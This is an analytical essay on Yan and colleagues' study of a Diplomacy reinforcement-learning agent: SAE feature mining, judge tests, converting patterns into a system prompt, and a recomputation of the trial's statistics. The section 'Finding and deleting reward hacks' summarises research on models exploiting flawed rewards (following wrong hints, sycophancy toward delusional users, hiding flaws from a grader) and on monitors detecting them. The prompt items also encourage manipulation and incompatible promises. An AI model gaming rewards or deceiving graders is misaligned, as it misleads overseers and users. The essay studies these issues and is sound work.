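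Yan and colleagues also ran their search with reward in place of training step. They describe applying the same scores to each trajectory's reward, without adjusting for step or group. Reward rose during the successful run, so this comparison resembles the ranking of all eight games above. This is a concern because *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that selecting features by how closely their averages followed the reward across checkpoints led to the same formatting features as before.

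Centres gained would be a safer measure of success than total reward, which includes a reward for messages and so could rank games highly just because they contain many duplicates. It is harder to tell whether a behaviour causes success, because a France that is already winning has more opportunity to make threats. One remedy is to count the behaviour in the first few phases and the centres gained afterwards, though early luck can still make an agent both bolder and more successful.

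The data are large enough for a within-group search to find only fairly strong patterns. The 900 trajectories in the main sample form 150 groups of six. Once each group's average is subtracted, a feature with no real correlation would typically show one within about 0.04 of zero. But with 262,000 features, the threshold would have to be about 0.17 to keep the expected number of false alarms to one at most. The full run has 200 groups of sixteen, which lowers the threshold to about 0.08. Testing a few dozen meta-features instead of every feature would lower it further.

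### Tests of the Diplomacy patterns

Yan and colleagues tested their hypotheses in three ways before the game trial. First, three developers of the Diplomacy training environment rated 54 hypotheses: all 14 from the text summaries, 20 meta-features, and 20 single features drawn at random from 200. Each hypothesis came with three examples, and the raters did not know which method had produced it. They answered yes or no to whether it was helpful, meaning that it aided understanding of the training and merited further study, and whether it was clear enough to apply to new examples.

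| Source | Helpful | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| Text summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Meta-features | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Grouping features clearly made them more appealing, though the plain summaries did slightly better. "Helpful" here meant helpful to a developer, so a hypothesis about a software fault could deserve a yes on both questions and still not belong in a prompt.

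To test the hypotheses without relying on opinion, the researchers used language models as judges. A judge read two 250-token excerpts, one from the first five training steps and one from the last five, and picked the later one (or, in some versions, the earlier one). It answered once without help and once after reading a hypothesis such as "ultimatums increase with training". The judges came from three model families, and the test used 50 pairs of excerpts.

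McNemar's test then compares the answers with and without the hypothesis. Pairs that the judge gets right both times, or wrong both times, show no effect and drop out. If the hypothesis corrects $b$ answers and spoils $c$, the exact two-sided p-value is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

when $b$ and $c$ differ. This is the probability of a split at least this uneven if corrections and errors were equally likely. For instance, 12 corrections and 3 new errors give $p \approx 0.035$, while 12 corrections and 5 new errors give $p \approx 0.14$.

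By this test, 26 of 29 meta-features (90%) significantly helped the judges, compared with 9 of 20 single features (45%) and 3 of 14 hypotheses from summaries (21%). The largest gain, 53 percentage points, came from the agent correcting itself mid-thought with words like "Wait". The Napoleonic persona added 46.8 points, and asking questions to gather intelligence added 44.

These results are less informative about training because of how the researchers chose the excerpts. For a behaviour that was supposed to increase, they took the late excerpt from a place where the feature was active and the early excerpt at random. Suppose a behaviour appears in 5% of excerpts throughout training, with no trend. The late excerpt will contain it by design, and the early one will lack it 95% of the time. A judge who follows the hypothesis, and guesses when both excerpts contain the behaviour, will be right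 97.5% of the time. The judge would do equally well if the behaviour had doubled from 5% to 10%. Passing the test therefore shows that a description matches the text that activates its feature, but evidence of a trend has to come from the earlier correlation.

Drawing both excerpts at random would test the trend, but it needs far more data. In the same example, accuracy would be 50% with no trend and 52.5% with a doubling, and detecting that difference reliably takes roughly 3,000 pairs. Yan and colleagues also tried this method. The average gain for single features was 7 points instead of 8, and the average for summaries was 8.3 points under both methods. This suggests that the other sampling method did not inflate the average for single features much. They do not report this comparison for meta-features, which had the most impressive results.

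The researchers also point out that the judges agreed much more once they had a hypothesis. Their agreement rose from 0.04 to 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and when all three agreed they were right 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the descriptions are clear but weaker evidence that the behaviour changed, because three judges given the same rule and an excerpt selected to fit it will tend to agree whether or not it did.

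The human study used a similar task. Thirty-two volunteers gave 277 answers about 18 hypotheses, with five pairs of excerpts for each hypothesis. Participants saw five pairs without hypotheses, then the same five with them. Seven of the 12 meta-features improved accuracy, as did one of the six hypotheses from summaries. Changes in accuracy ranged from +52 points for "spheres of sovereignty", the use of possessive language to claim territory, to −48 for decreasing trouble with the order-submission tool.

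Those differences do not quite measure what the study's design calls for. Subtracting each one from the accuracy with the hypothesis should give the accuracy without it, which ought to vary because some pairs are easier than others. It barely varies at all, as these six examples show:

| Hypothesis | Accuracy with it | Reported difference | Implied baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres of sovereignty | 1.00 | +0.52 | 0.48 |
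| Anti-German focus | 0.89 | +0.41 | 0.48 |
| Military strength | 0.62 | +0.15 | 0.47 |
| Reciprocal exchange | 0.46 | −0.02 | 0.48 |
| Risk tolerance | 0.22 | −0.26 | 0.48 |
| Declining tool trouble | 0.00 | −0.48 | 0.48 |

The other 12 hypotheses also imply a baseline of 0.48. The researchers therefore seem to have compared every hypothesis with one pooled baseline instead of the baseline for its own five pairs. If people could already order the "spheres of sovereignty" pairs correctly 80% of the time, for example, the hypothesis would have added 20 points, not 52. The paired McNemar test the researchers describe would avoid this problem, but the published differences do not.

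The sample is also small. The 32 people answered at most ten questions each, or 320 in total, so the 277 answers must cover both conditions, with about eight per hypothesis in each. With eight answers each, random guessing would still put about five of the 18 hypotheses at 75% or above or at 25% or below, and eleven scored in that range. Some of the effects are therefore probably real, but the ranking is unreliable, especially since everyone judged the same few pairs. Another difficulty is that people always saw the hypotheses second, after they had already practised on the pairs.

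Yan and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to sparse features. Several pairs for the hypothesis about foreign languages contained no foreign language, so people looking for it had no evidence to judge by. Short excerpts also disadvantaged the summary hypotheses, since a player can't tell from 250 tokens that early elimination is becoming rarer. The pattern of anti-German aggression, which did well, is visible in a single message.

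All of these tests measure whether a pattern appeals to people or helps them recognise late transcripts, not whether it helps the agent win. Corrupted text would be an excellent clue to training stage if it were common enough. A sound opening that the agent used from the first training step would be useless as a clue, even though it might be the best advice available. The selection also did not strictly follow the test results, since three of the ten patterns in the prompt had negative differences in the human study, including calculated risk-taking at −26 points.

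### Checking the features themselves

The tests above don't check whether an SAE feature with a convincing label represents anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then described each feature, and the researchers measured how well the description predicted which words would activate it. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores for random and trained models were similar.

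But features from random models mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A description can therefore score highly even if its feature only detects specific words.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the SAE instead of the language model. In one version, they kept each feature's direction close to its random starting point. On tests of how well descriptions predict activation, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 and fully trained ones scored 0.90. On tests of whether a feature could identify a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, the restricted SAEs scored 0.69 and the fully trained ones 0.72. The researchers suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

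Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features to check which ones an SAE recovered. When some features were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all among the most common. One of the three was JumpReLU, the type used on the Diplomacy transcripts. If real data behave similarly, the SAE will often miss rare manoeuvres, however important they are. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as proof that SAEs are useless.

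These findings matter less here than they would in a study of the trained agent's internal workings. The Diplomacy method uses features only as labels for text, and a feature that reliably detects the word "empire" is a good label even if it comes from a random network. But the findings weaken the case for using an SAE at all. One could test how much the SAE's training contributed by repeating the Diplomacy search with a partly randomised SAE and counting how many of its meta-features pass the judge test.

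A feature that detects words is mislabelled if its label describes something deeper. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, many using Gemma 3 and Gemma Scope 2, the same families as the Diplomacy reader and its SAE. For each combination, they took the 100 features whose activity was most elevated on worked reasoning compared with ordinary text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active.

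The researchers then used a language model to examine 248 of the remaining features. For each feature, the model wrote text that contained no reasoning but was meant to activate the feature, and paraphrased real reasoning in ways meant to leave it inactive. None of the 248 met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The criteria were strict, and the result does not rule out that several features together represent reasoning.

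Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this. They model the activation for a behaviour as a fixed cue plus a part that varies with wording, spread over $n$ directions and scaled by $b$. An SAE pays a penalty $\lambda$ for each unit of feature activity. In their idealised model, the share of the varying part's energy (its squared size) that survives is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

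With $\lambda/b = 0.5$, the limit is about 48% for 16 directions and 1.4% for 100. The more ways there are to express a behaviour, the more the SAE will favour whatever stock phrase comes with it. This may help explain why the Diplomacy features captured royal titles and treaty vocabulary, which vary little in wording, while betrayal, which can be worded in almost any way, appeared in the summaries.

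The self-correction pattern, the most successful hypothesis in the judge test, shows what can go wrong. Its label suggests an agent that catches its own mistakes, but the feature may respond mainly to the word "Wait". In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) analysed more than a million reasoning traces and found that changes of approach midway were rare and seldom improved accuracy. *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a training run in which reflection became more frequent but the share of correct reflections stayed at 20% to 30%. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) reports that earlier studies found self-reflection in models before any reinforcement learning, where it did not raise accuracy by itself.

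Telling a model to say "wait" more often would therefore probably achieve little. But d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also found that prompting a model to reconsider when it was highly uncertain reliably improved accuracy. The benefit seems to depend on when the model reconsiders, which a count of the word "wait" does not measure.

Features can also miss the behaviour they are supposed to track. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model passages that activated a feature, asked it for similar ones, and measured the share of new passages on which the feature was active, which they call its sensitivity. Of 1,347 features with highly accurate descriptions, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation by the language model does not explain these failures, because people rated 79% of the passages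 that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for genuine examples.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million, so the Diplomacy SAE, with 262,000, may be somewhere between. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) warns that an insensitive feature can still look coherent to anyone who reads only its strongest examples, which is how researchers usually label features.

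Low sensitivity can create a false trend. Suppose an agent issues 100 ultimatums at every step, and a feature detects 90% of those worded as "either… or" but only 40% of the rest. If half of the early ultimatums use the "either… or" form, the feature detects 65 of them. If all of the late ultimatums use it, the feature detects 90. The feature then shows a 38% increase, although only the wording has changed. The keyword counts in the Diplomacy study do not rule this out, since they depend on wording too. Having a language model count ultimatums by meaning in a random sample of messages would be a better check.

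In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) grade evidence by the claim it supports. A label based only on selected examples is weak evidence of what a feature means. A label that predicts activation on new text is better evidence, and one that also excludes similar but different cases is stronger still. For ultimatums, such a case might be a firm refusal that offers no choice. The judge test didn't require this distinction because it used random excerpts for comparison, but a prompt needs it because an agent told to issue ultimatums might otherwise just become rude.

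### From a correlation to an effect

A pattern that distinguishes good games from bad ones within a group may not help when added to a prompt, even if it is well described. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, studied a similar gap inside language models, where researchers usually find features by correlation but then use them by intervention, such as switching a feature off. In one example, Gemma 2 completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Switching off the top-ranked feature for this task hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

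Across the four combinations of model and SAE tested, predictions based on correlation got the direction of the effect right in only 17% to 35% of the cases where switching off a feature had any effect. A method that calculates how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in its activations was right in 91% to 97%. Features chosen by this method also had larger effects on new prompts than features chosen by correlation or rank tests, which are the kinds of scores the Diplomacy search used.

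Guo and colleagues prove that more observations of the same kind need not close the gap. Suppose an output depends on two quantities, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and $h_2$ is zero in every observed case. The rules $F = h_1$ and $F = h_1 + 5h_2$ then fit the data equally well, so no number of such observations can show which is right. But if someone raises $h_2$ by 1, the first rule predicts no change and the second predicts a rise of 5.

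Mining a trained agent's transcripts leaves a similar gap. The transcripts show how ultimatums worked for an agent that had also learned when to issue them and how to back them up with its armies. They don't include games where an untrained agent issues ultimatums because a prompt told it to. The method that worked for Guo and colleagues can't fill this gap because it measures small changes to a model's activations rather than the effect of a new instruction over a whole game.

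Playing a few games with the standard prompt first can narrow the list by showing what the untrained agent already does. If it proposes specific exchanges as often as the trained agent does, telling it to do so would add little, even if the pattern predicts success. If it rarely proposes them, the instruction could help, but testing that requires games played with the instruction in the prompt.

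## Writing the patterns into a system prompt or scaffold

Someone still has to turn a chosen pattern into something the untrained agent can use. It can take four forms:

| Form | Example for Diplomacy |
|---|---|
| Rule | "Offer a specific concession in return for a specific commitment." |
| Demonstration | A message in which the trained agent makes such an offer |
| Warning | "A unit that holds usually wastes its turn." |
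| Scaffold change | Code that rejects illegal orders |

A rule is short, easy to check and easy to delete, and it can state when it applies, but it helps only if the model follows it. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used GEPA to write system prompts for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. One task rewarded the model for repeating an answer it had apparently given earlier. A system prompt that explained this strategy earned an average reward of only 0.69, because the user's message told the model not to anchor on its previous response. Removing that line raised the reward to 0.87.

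A demonstration can show things that are hard to describe, such as tone, length and format, but the model may imitate any part of it. Biddulph and Carroll found that examples of a behaviour can produce it even if no instruction in the prompt describes it.

Warnings suit bad habits that the untrained agent already has. An article in Every describes early attempts to stop models from holding still in Diplomacy. In Mistral-Small, holding fell from 58.9% to 45.8% with a rule to support its own attacks first, and fell again when the next version added a warning that nearly every hold wastes a turn. Features that decline during training, such as those for tool errors, are a natural source of warnings. A warning against corrupted text would be pointless unless the untrained agent produces it.

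A scaffold change works whether or not the model follows instructions, so it suits mechanical steps with one right answer. Code is much less suited to judging when a threat will work. A scaffold change can also improve the information the model receives. Duffy and colleagues, for instance, used game data to revise their text version of the board.

### Turning "ultimatums" into a rule

Yan and colleagues state the ultimatums meta-feature as a hypothesis: "Agents increasingly issue ultimatums with binary choices and clear consequences as training progresses." An agent can't act on a trend, so the prompt writer drops the trend and rephrases the behaviour as a command. In the trial prompt, the hypothesis became "Present binary choices with explicit consequences."

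This leaves out when to issue an ultimatum, to whom, and whether to carry out the threat. The meta-feature can't supply these details because it measures only how strongly the pattern appears in the text. A writer could look for them by comparing ultimatums from better and worse games in the same group, noting which ones the other player obeyed and where France's units stood at the time.

Suppose the comparison suggests that ultimatums work mainly when France can retaliate at once. The rule might then become:

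> If a neighbour threatens one of your supply centres and your units can retaliate this turn, send one message that states what the neighbour must do, by when, and what you will do otherwise. Write orders that match the message. Do not threaten a power whose support you need.

A demonstration could accompany it, such as this message to England: "Take your fleet out of the Channel this autumn and I will leave Belgium to you. If it stays, I will support Germany into Belgium." The message gives England a real choice. Because a person wrote it for this purpose, it leaves out the trained agent's other habits.

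### Turning the finish_phase feature into a scaffold change

The comparison between the successful and failed training runs produced a pattern better suited to code. The two runs earned similar rewards until step 9, so Yan and colleagues checked whether the transcripts differed earlier. At each step, they took 20 SAE features and trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict which run a trajectory came from. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random trajectory from the successful run above a random one from the failed run. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC rose to at least 0.8 from step 6 onward and was nearly perfect after step 9.

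A single feature was responsible for the result, the one for `finish_phase`, the phase-ending tool that only the successful agent learned to use. This feature stayed roughly constant in the failed run but changed sharply from step 6 in the successful one.

The three-step lead is weaker evidence of an early warning than it may seem. Any two training runs diverge, so a classifier can often learn to distinguish them even if both are going well. One run of each kind is too few to show how often a flat `finish_phase` feature precedes failure. Counting `finish_phase` calls in the logs would probably have shown the same difference, if someone had thought to do it.

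Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL*, the model card for a trained adapter whose settings match the successful run, helps explain why the tool mattered so much. France starts with three centres and earns 0.2 points per phase for each additional one, so with five centres it earns 4 points over ten phases but only 1.6 over four. An agent that doesn't end its phases can spend up to 40 turns in each, and the run deducted 0.5 points from trajectories that exceeded a token limit. Average reward rose from 2.20 to 7.01 over the run, while the average number of centres rose only from 3.93 to 4.87. Part of the increase in reward may therefore have come from completing more phases.

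The simplest fix is a line in the prompt such as "When your orders are final, call `finish_phase`." A scaffold change makes the step less dependent on the model:

1. If the agent calls `finish_phase`, the program ends the phase as usual.
2. If the game has accepted the agent's orders and the agent then takes a turn without sending a message or using a tool, the program ends the phase itself.
3. If only five turns remain, the program reminds the agent to submit its orders.

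Ending the phase as soon as orders arrive would be simpler, but the agent might want to submit provisional orders and revise them after hearing from a neighbour. The average game also grew from 117 to 221 turns during training, according to Good Start Labs. Some of the extra turns probably went on duplicate messages, but these figures aren't evidence that short phases are good in themselves.

The change is useful only in software that relies on the agent to end its own phases. An experiment on diplomatic advice should include it in both arms, because otherwise a gain from the software fix could be mistaken for better negotiation.

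### The ten-item prompt

For the trial, Yan and colleagues used only rules and demonstrations. They appended ten headings to France's system prompt, each followed by a one-line rule and three excerpts demonstrating it. The rules total about 80 words and the excerpts well over a thousand.

The text opens by telling the agent that the patterns "correlate with successful training runs", although only one run succeeded. It also calls the excerpts "examples of effective behavior". The researchers describe them elsewhere as three random examples of each pattern, and random selection cannot ensure that an excerpt shows effective play, or even the pattern in the heading. Every item has at least one excerpt that fits poorly:

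| Item | Where the appendix lists the pattern | An excerpt that fits poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition building | SAE | France names its rivals but proposes no alliance |
| Reciprocal exchange | SAE | France tells Russia its plans, offering and requesting nothing |
| Game-theoretic reasoning | SAE | France notes that it has no border with Austria |
| Formal non-aggression pacts | SAE | France tells Russia that their aims don't conflict but proposes no pact |
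| Military strength | SAE | France complains of aggression and demands a withdrawal |
| Clear ultimatums | SAE | France announces an attack and offers no choice |
| Spheres of sovereignty | SAE | France promises never to enter Burgundy |
| Machiavellian self-reflection in the diary | SAE | France makes an announcement to all powers |
| Anti-German focus | Text summaries | France counts on support from Picardy while moving its army out |
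| Calculated risk-taking | Text summaries | France plans safe moves and wants to avoid early conflict |

Some of the excerpts also conflict. France gives up Burgundy in one, calls it vital in the next, and attacks it in the opening recommended under risk-taking. Each position may have made sense in its original game, but the prompt leaves out the circumstances. Several excerpts mention a French army in Munich, which an agent at the start of 1901 does not have.

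The way SAE examples are found may explain some of the poor fits. A feature can respond to a word or phrase without the whole behaviour, so the feature for "our" and "your" could be active in a message that makes no territorial claim. A prompt writer could avoid poor fits by checking each excerpt against its rule, choosing from the better games in each group, and using early messages to illustrate early play.

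Yan and colleagues credit the last two items to the SAE but list them under text summaries, and the prompt's wording is close to that of the summaries. The summaries mention attacks on Germany and "refusal of German DMZ proposals" (a DMZ is a demilitarised zone that both sides agree to leave empty). The prompt instructs France to "refuse disadvantageous DMZ proposals". The summaries also describe risky opening moves, similar to the bold ones called for in the prompt. The SAE may still have found similar patterns, since the researchers tested 29 meta-features and the appendix lists only 12 SAE hypotheses.

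The researchers chose the patterns partly by judging what would make good advice. The SAE list also includes imperial role-play, foreign languages and corrupted text, but none has a heading in the prompt. The researchers left out role-play even though it was one of the patterns that most helped people and language models recognise late transcripts.

### What else comes with the patterns

Excerpts in a prompt can still show a behaviour after its heading is left out. In one example of treaty language, France addresses "Esteemed Turkey" and compares "our empires", and "empires" appears again under spheres of sovereignty. An untrained agent could pick up the imperial style from these excerpts without being told to use it.

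Biddulph and Carroll saw similar effects when they removed instructions to exploit a reward. In one case, describing the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. In another, a list of suggested jargon that included "Quantum" and "RFID" led the model to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Neither passage described the unwanted behaviour.

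The excerpts may also lead the agent to send too many messages. No single excerpt shows the trained agent's habit of sending duplicates, but most of the thirty excerpts are messages, and the prompt has no advice to stop writing when the agent has nothing to add.

The prompt's rule on self-reflection tells the agent to think explicitly about "strategic manipulation", and a diary excerpt records both an alliance with England against Germany and a demilitarised zone agreed with Germany. This may help an agent win at Diplomacy, but the same text would be a poor choice for an agent that negotiates contracts.

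### Finding and deleting reward hacks

Biddulph and Carroll tested whether people can find and delete unwanted strategies more easily in a prompt than in a model's weights. They built three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards:

| Task | What the model should do | What the reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions correctly | Following a hint to a wrong answer, present in half of the questions |
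| Targeted Sycophancy | Respond sensibly to delusional ideas | Agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically |
| Word Chain | Link two words through common phrases and criticise the result | Hiding flaws from a grader that reads the criticism |

GEPA used a stronger language model to write the system prompts. For comparison, the researchers trained the same 30-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. They measured the monitor's recall, which is the share of reward-exploiting responses for which a judge found the strategy stated in the prompt or, for the trained models, in the written reasoning.

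In all three tasks, models that often exploited the reward were easier to detect from their prompts. The judge was usually right when it flagged a prompt. Depending on the task, 78% to 87% of flagged prompts led the model to exploit the reward in at least 40% of the cases where it could.

Part of this clarity came from the instructions to the prompt writer. In three of the four versions of the method, the researchers explicitly asked the writer to write down reward hacks. For Word Chain prompts that caused frequent hacking, recall was 0.93 with this request, 0.32 without it (from a single optimisation run), and 0.01 for the trained models' reasoning. The researchers also chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning, which puts monitoring that reasoning at a disadvantage.

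They then had Gemini 3 Pro delete the exploits and keep the rest, a step they call sanitisation. True reward, which measures what the designers wanted, generally rose, and hacking fell. The cleanup worked less well in Word Chain when the instructions gave only a general definition of reward hacking:

| Word Chain prompt | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before sanitisation | 0.39 | 47% |
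| After, with the exploit described | 0.49 | 25% |
| After, with a general definition only | 0.41 | 43% |

These averages have standard errors of up to 10 percentage points for the hacking rate, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain. The general definition failed partly because Gemini had no information that users had asked for criticism, so it did not treat an instruction to omit criticism as a problem. In the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

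Even the specific version can miss bad advice. One published Word Chain prompt recommends linking words through phrases such as "the car", which it calls "high-scoring", although the task asks for set phrases like "fast food". This advice survived sanitisation because Gemini had instructions to remove only the failure to self-criticise.

Deleting text can also change the scope of what remains. One Targeted Sycophancy prompt told the model to agree with trusting users and to correct sceptical ones compassionately. After sanitisation, only the second instruction remained, and it applied to everyone. That was the desired result here, but removing half of a conditional strategy from a Diplomacy prompt could leave bad advice.

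In a part of the study that closely resembles the Diplomacy project, Biddulph and Carroll used no SAE. They showed the prompt writer responses from a model trained by reinforcement learning, along with their rewards, and asked it to help the untrained model match them. Adding these examples to the optimisation raised the final reward in Word Chain by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes in Targeted Sycophancy (+0.04) and Hinted MMLU (−0.02) were not statistically significant. These figures use the flawed reward, so a higher score may only mean that the prompt was better at passing on the trained model's exploits. In two of the three tasks, no prompt fully matched reinforcement learning even on that reward.

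Long prompts are harder to check, so the researchers also looked for passages they could delete without losing reward. A language model split each prompt into pieces and proposed combinations to remove. In all three tasks, they could cut prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the reward and leaving the exploits no harder to spot. One prompt for Word Chain shrank from 1,787 characters to 663, and its reward changed from 0.63 to 0.65.

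The same search would be impractical for Diplomacy. It tried 100 shortened versions of each prompt on 100 examples, for a total of 10,000 short responses. Doing the same for Diplomacy would take thousands of games, and the original trial had only twenty. A person can still remove much of the unnecessary material by hand, starting with excerpts that don't illustrate their rule.

For the rest, the designer has to decide which behaviours are acceptable in the new setting. If deception is unacceptable, the designer has to remove the self-reflection item, along with excerpts elsewhere that show France making incompatible promises. Traces of unwanted behaviour can survive in the style of the remaining text, so the designer should then play test games and count duplicate messages and broken promises as well as supply centres.

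## The Diplomacy trial and what its numbers show

Yan and colleagues tested their ten-item addition to the prompt by having an untrained Qwen3 model play France with and without it. The other six powers used the standard prompt in both conditions.

| France's prompt | Average game score | ± |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.20 | 2.24 |
| Standard plus ten patterns | 43.65 | 8.06 |

The difference is 5.45 points, or about 14% of the baseline score. A two-sided t-test gave t = 2.91 and p = 0.006, and the researchers concluded that their method produces practically useful findings. But the t and p values do not fit the ten games per arm that the paper describes.

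The account of the trial also doesn't give the size of the Qwen3 model, which model played the other six powers, or the year games stopped. Alexander Duffy and Tyler Marques, who helped build the Diplomacy software, ran the trial, so it may have followed that software's standard benchmark. In that benchmark, each model plays France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, and the games stop in 1925.

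### What raises the score

The game score counts years survived, supply centres and a bonus for early wins. Unlike the training reward, it has no term for messages, so an agent can't raise it just by sending more of them. Messages can still help indirectly, by winning support or putting off an attack, which is how a prompt about diplomacy ought to help.

An early win raises France's score sharply. If games stop in 1925, a France that survives without winning holds at most 17 centres and scores at most 25 + 17 = 42. A win in 1925 scores at least 43, and a win in 1912 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 13 = 56. The average with the ten patterns is 43.65, so France must have won some of those games. The scores in the baseline arm are so close together that France can have won at most one game in ten, or three in twenty.

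### Recomputing the test

The t-statistic is the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error, which measures how much that difference would typically vary by luck if someone repeated the trial. If the ± figures are standard deviations, which describe the spread of individual games, and each arm has $n$ games, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{8.06^2 + 2.24^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{69.98}{n}}$$

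With ten games per arm, the standard error is 2.65, so $t = 5.45 / 2.65 = 2.06$. With twenty, it is 1.87, so $t = 5.45 / 1.87 = 2.91$, which is the published value.

Converting $t$ to a p-value requires the degrees of freedom, which reflect how well the data pin down the spread. Student's test assumes that both arms have the same underlying variance (the square of the standard deviation) and uses $2n - 2$. Welch's test drops that assumption, which suits this trial better because the spreads differ so much. When the arms are the same size, its degrees of freedom are

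$$\nu = (n-1)\,\frac{(s_1^2 + s_0^2)^2}{s_1^4 + s_0^4}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the two standard deviations. Ten games per arm give $\nu = 9 \times 4{,}897 / 4{,}245 \approx 10.4$.

| | Ten games per arm | Twenty games per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 2.65 | 1.87 |
| $t$ | 2.06 | 2.91 |
| p-value, Student | 0.054 | 0.006 |
| p-value, Welch | 0.065 | 0.008 |
| 95% interval for the gain, Welch | −0.4 to 11.3 | 1.6 to 9.3 |

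With ten games per arm, the result narrowly misses the usual 0.05 significance threshold, and the data are compatible with anything from no gain to a gain of 11 points. With twenty games per arm, the evidence for some gain is fairly strong, but the size of the gain is still very uncertain.

Reading the ± figures differently doesn't remove the discrepancy. If they were standard errors, $t$ would be about 0.65, and if they were half-widths of 95% intervals, about 1.3. Someone may have entered the total of twenty games as the size of each arm when running the test, or the researchers may have played twenty games per arm and described them incorrectly.

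The averages suggest twenty scores per arm rather than ten. Every part of the game score is a whole number, so the total must be too. An average of 43.65 would require a total of 873 across twenty scores, but an impossible 436.5 across ten.

The baseline's standard deviation also fits twenty whole-number scores but not ten. For ten whole numbers to average 38.20 with a standard deviation that rounds to 2.24, their squares would have to add up to between 14,637.36 and 14,637.76, and there is no whole number in that range. For twenty, the range is 29,279.71 to 29,280.56, which contains 29,280.

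This argument depends on the assumption that the trial used the published scoring formula unchanged. The revised paper still reports ten games per arm and t = 2.91, so the discrepancy remains unresolved, though the individual scores would resolve it.

### Why the scores vary more with the new prompt

The variance is 65.0 with the ten patterns and 5.0 without them. A standard test for equal variances gives a p-value below 0.001 even with ten games per arm, although that test is unreliable when scores don't roughly follow a bell curve. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt increased the variance but don't investigate why.

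A few early wins could account for both the higher average and the wider spread. Suppose that 14 of 20 games went much as before and averaged 39, while the other six were wins averaging 54.5, about what France would score for winning with 18 centres in 1913 or 1914. The overall average would be 43.65, and moderate variation within the two groups would bring the standard deviation to about 8. In that case, the prompt would have greatly improved the score in only a few games.

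The prompt might also have made France reckless, so that it won more often but also collapsed more often. The figures limit how often this can have happened, because an elimination in 1910 scores only 10, and in an arm of twenty games a single one would account for over 90% of the spread. The average may still include one or two eliminations. Anyone choosing a prompt would want to know how many wins and eliminations each arm had, and how many centres France held in the remaining games.

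The baseline results also seem to vary unusually little between games. In the benchmark, Duffy and colleagues report 35.4 ± 2.1 for Qwen3-235B-A22B over twenty games. The ± appears to be the half-width of a 95% interval, because that reading reproduces the p-value they give for a comparison of two other models. If so, the standard deviation for single games is about 4.8, more than twice the 2.24 in the trial's baseline. The baseline games may have varied less by chance, or the two set-ups may have differed.

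The baseline average is also 2.8 points above the benchmark's, about half the gain credited to the patterns. If the trial used the same model, differences in software, opponents or luck can shift the score by a large fraction of the effect being studied. A repeat of the trial should therefore run both arms with the same software and over the same period, instead of comparing new games with an old baseline.

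### How many games a repeat would need

Before a repeat, researchers have to decide how large a gain they want to be able to detect. The chance of detecting a gain of a given size is the experiment's power, and 80% is a common target. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts the standard sample-size formula to tests of language models. For two separate sets of games, it becomes

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,(s_1^2 + s_0^2)}{\delta^2}$$

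where $n$ is the number of games per arm and $\delta$ is the gain to detect. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 and $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84. With the trial's figures,

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 69.98}{5.45^2} \approx 18.5$$

which rounds up to 19 games per arm. Halving the gain makes the requirement four times as large:

| True gain in points | Games per arm, 80% power | Games per arm, 90% power |
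|---|---|---|
| 5.45 (as published) | 19 | 25 |
| 4 | 35 | 46 |
| 2.73 (half as large) | 74 | 100 |
| 2 | 138 | 184 |

The formula treats the variances as known. Estimating them from the games adds about two games per arm in the top row and makes little difference in the lower rows. With ten games per arm, an experiment would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the full published gain.

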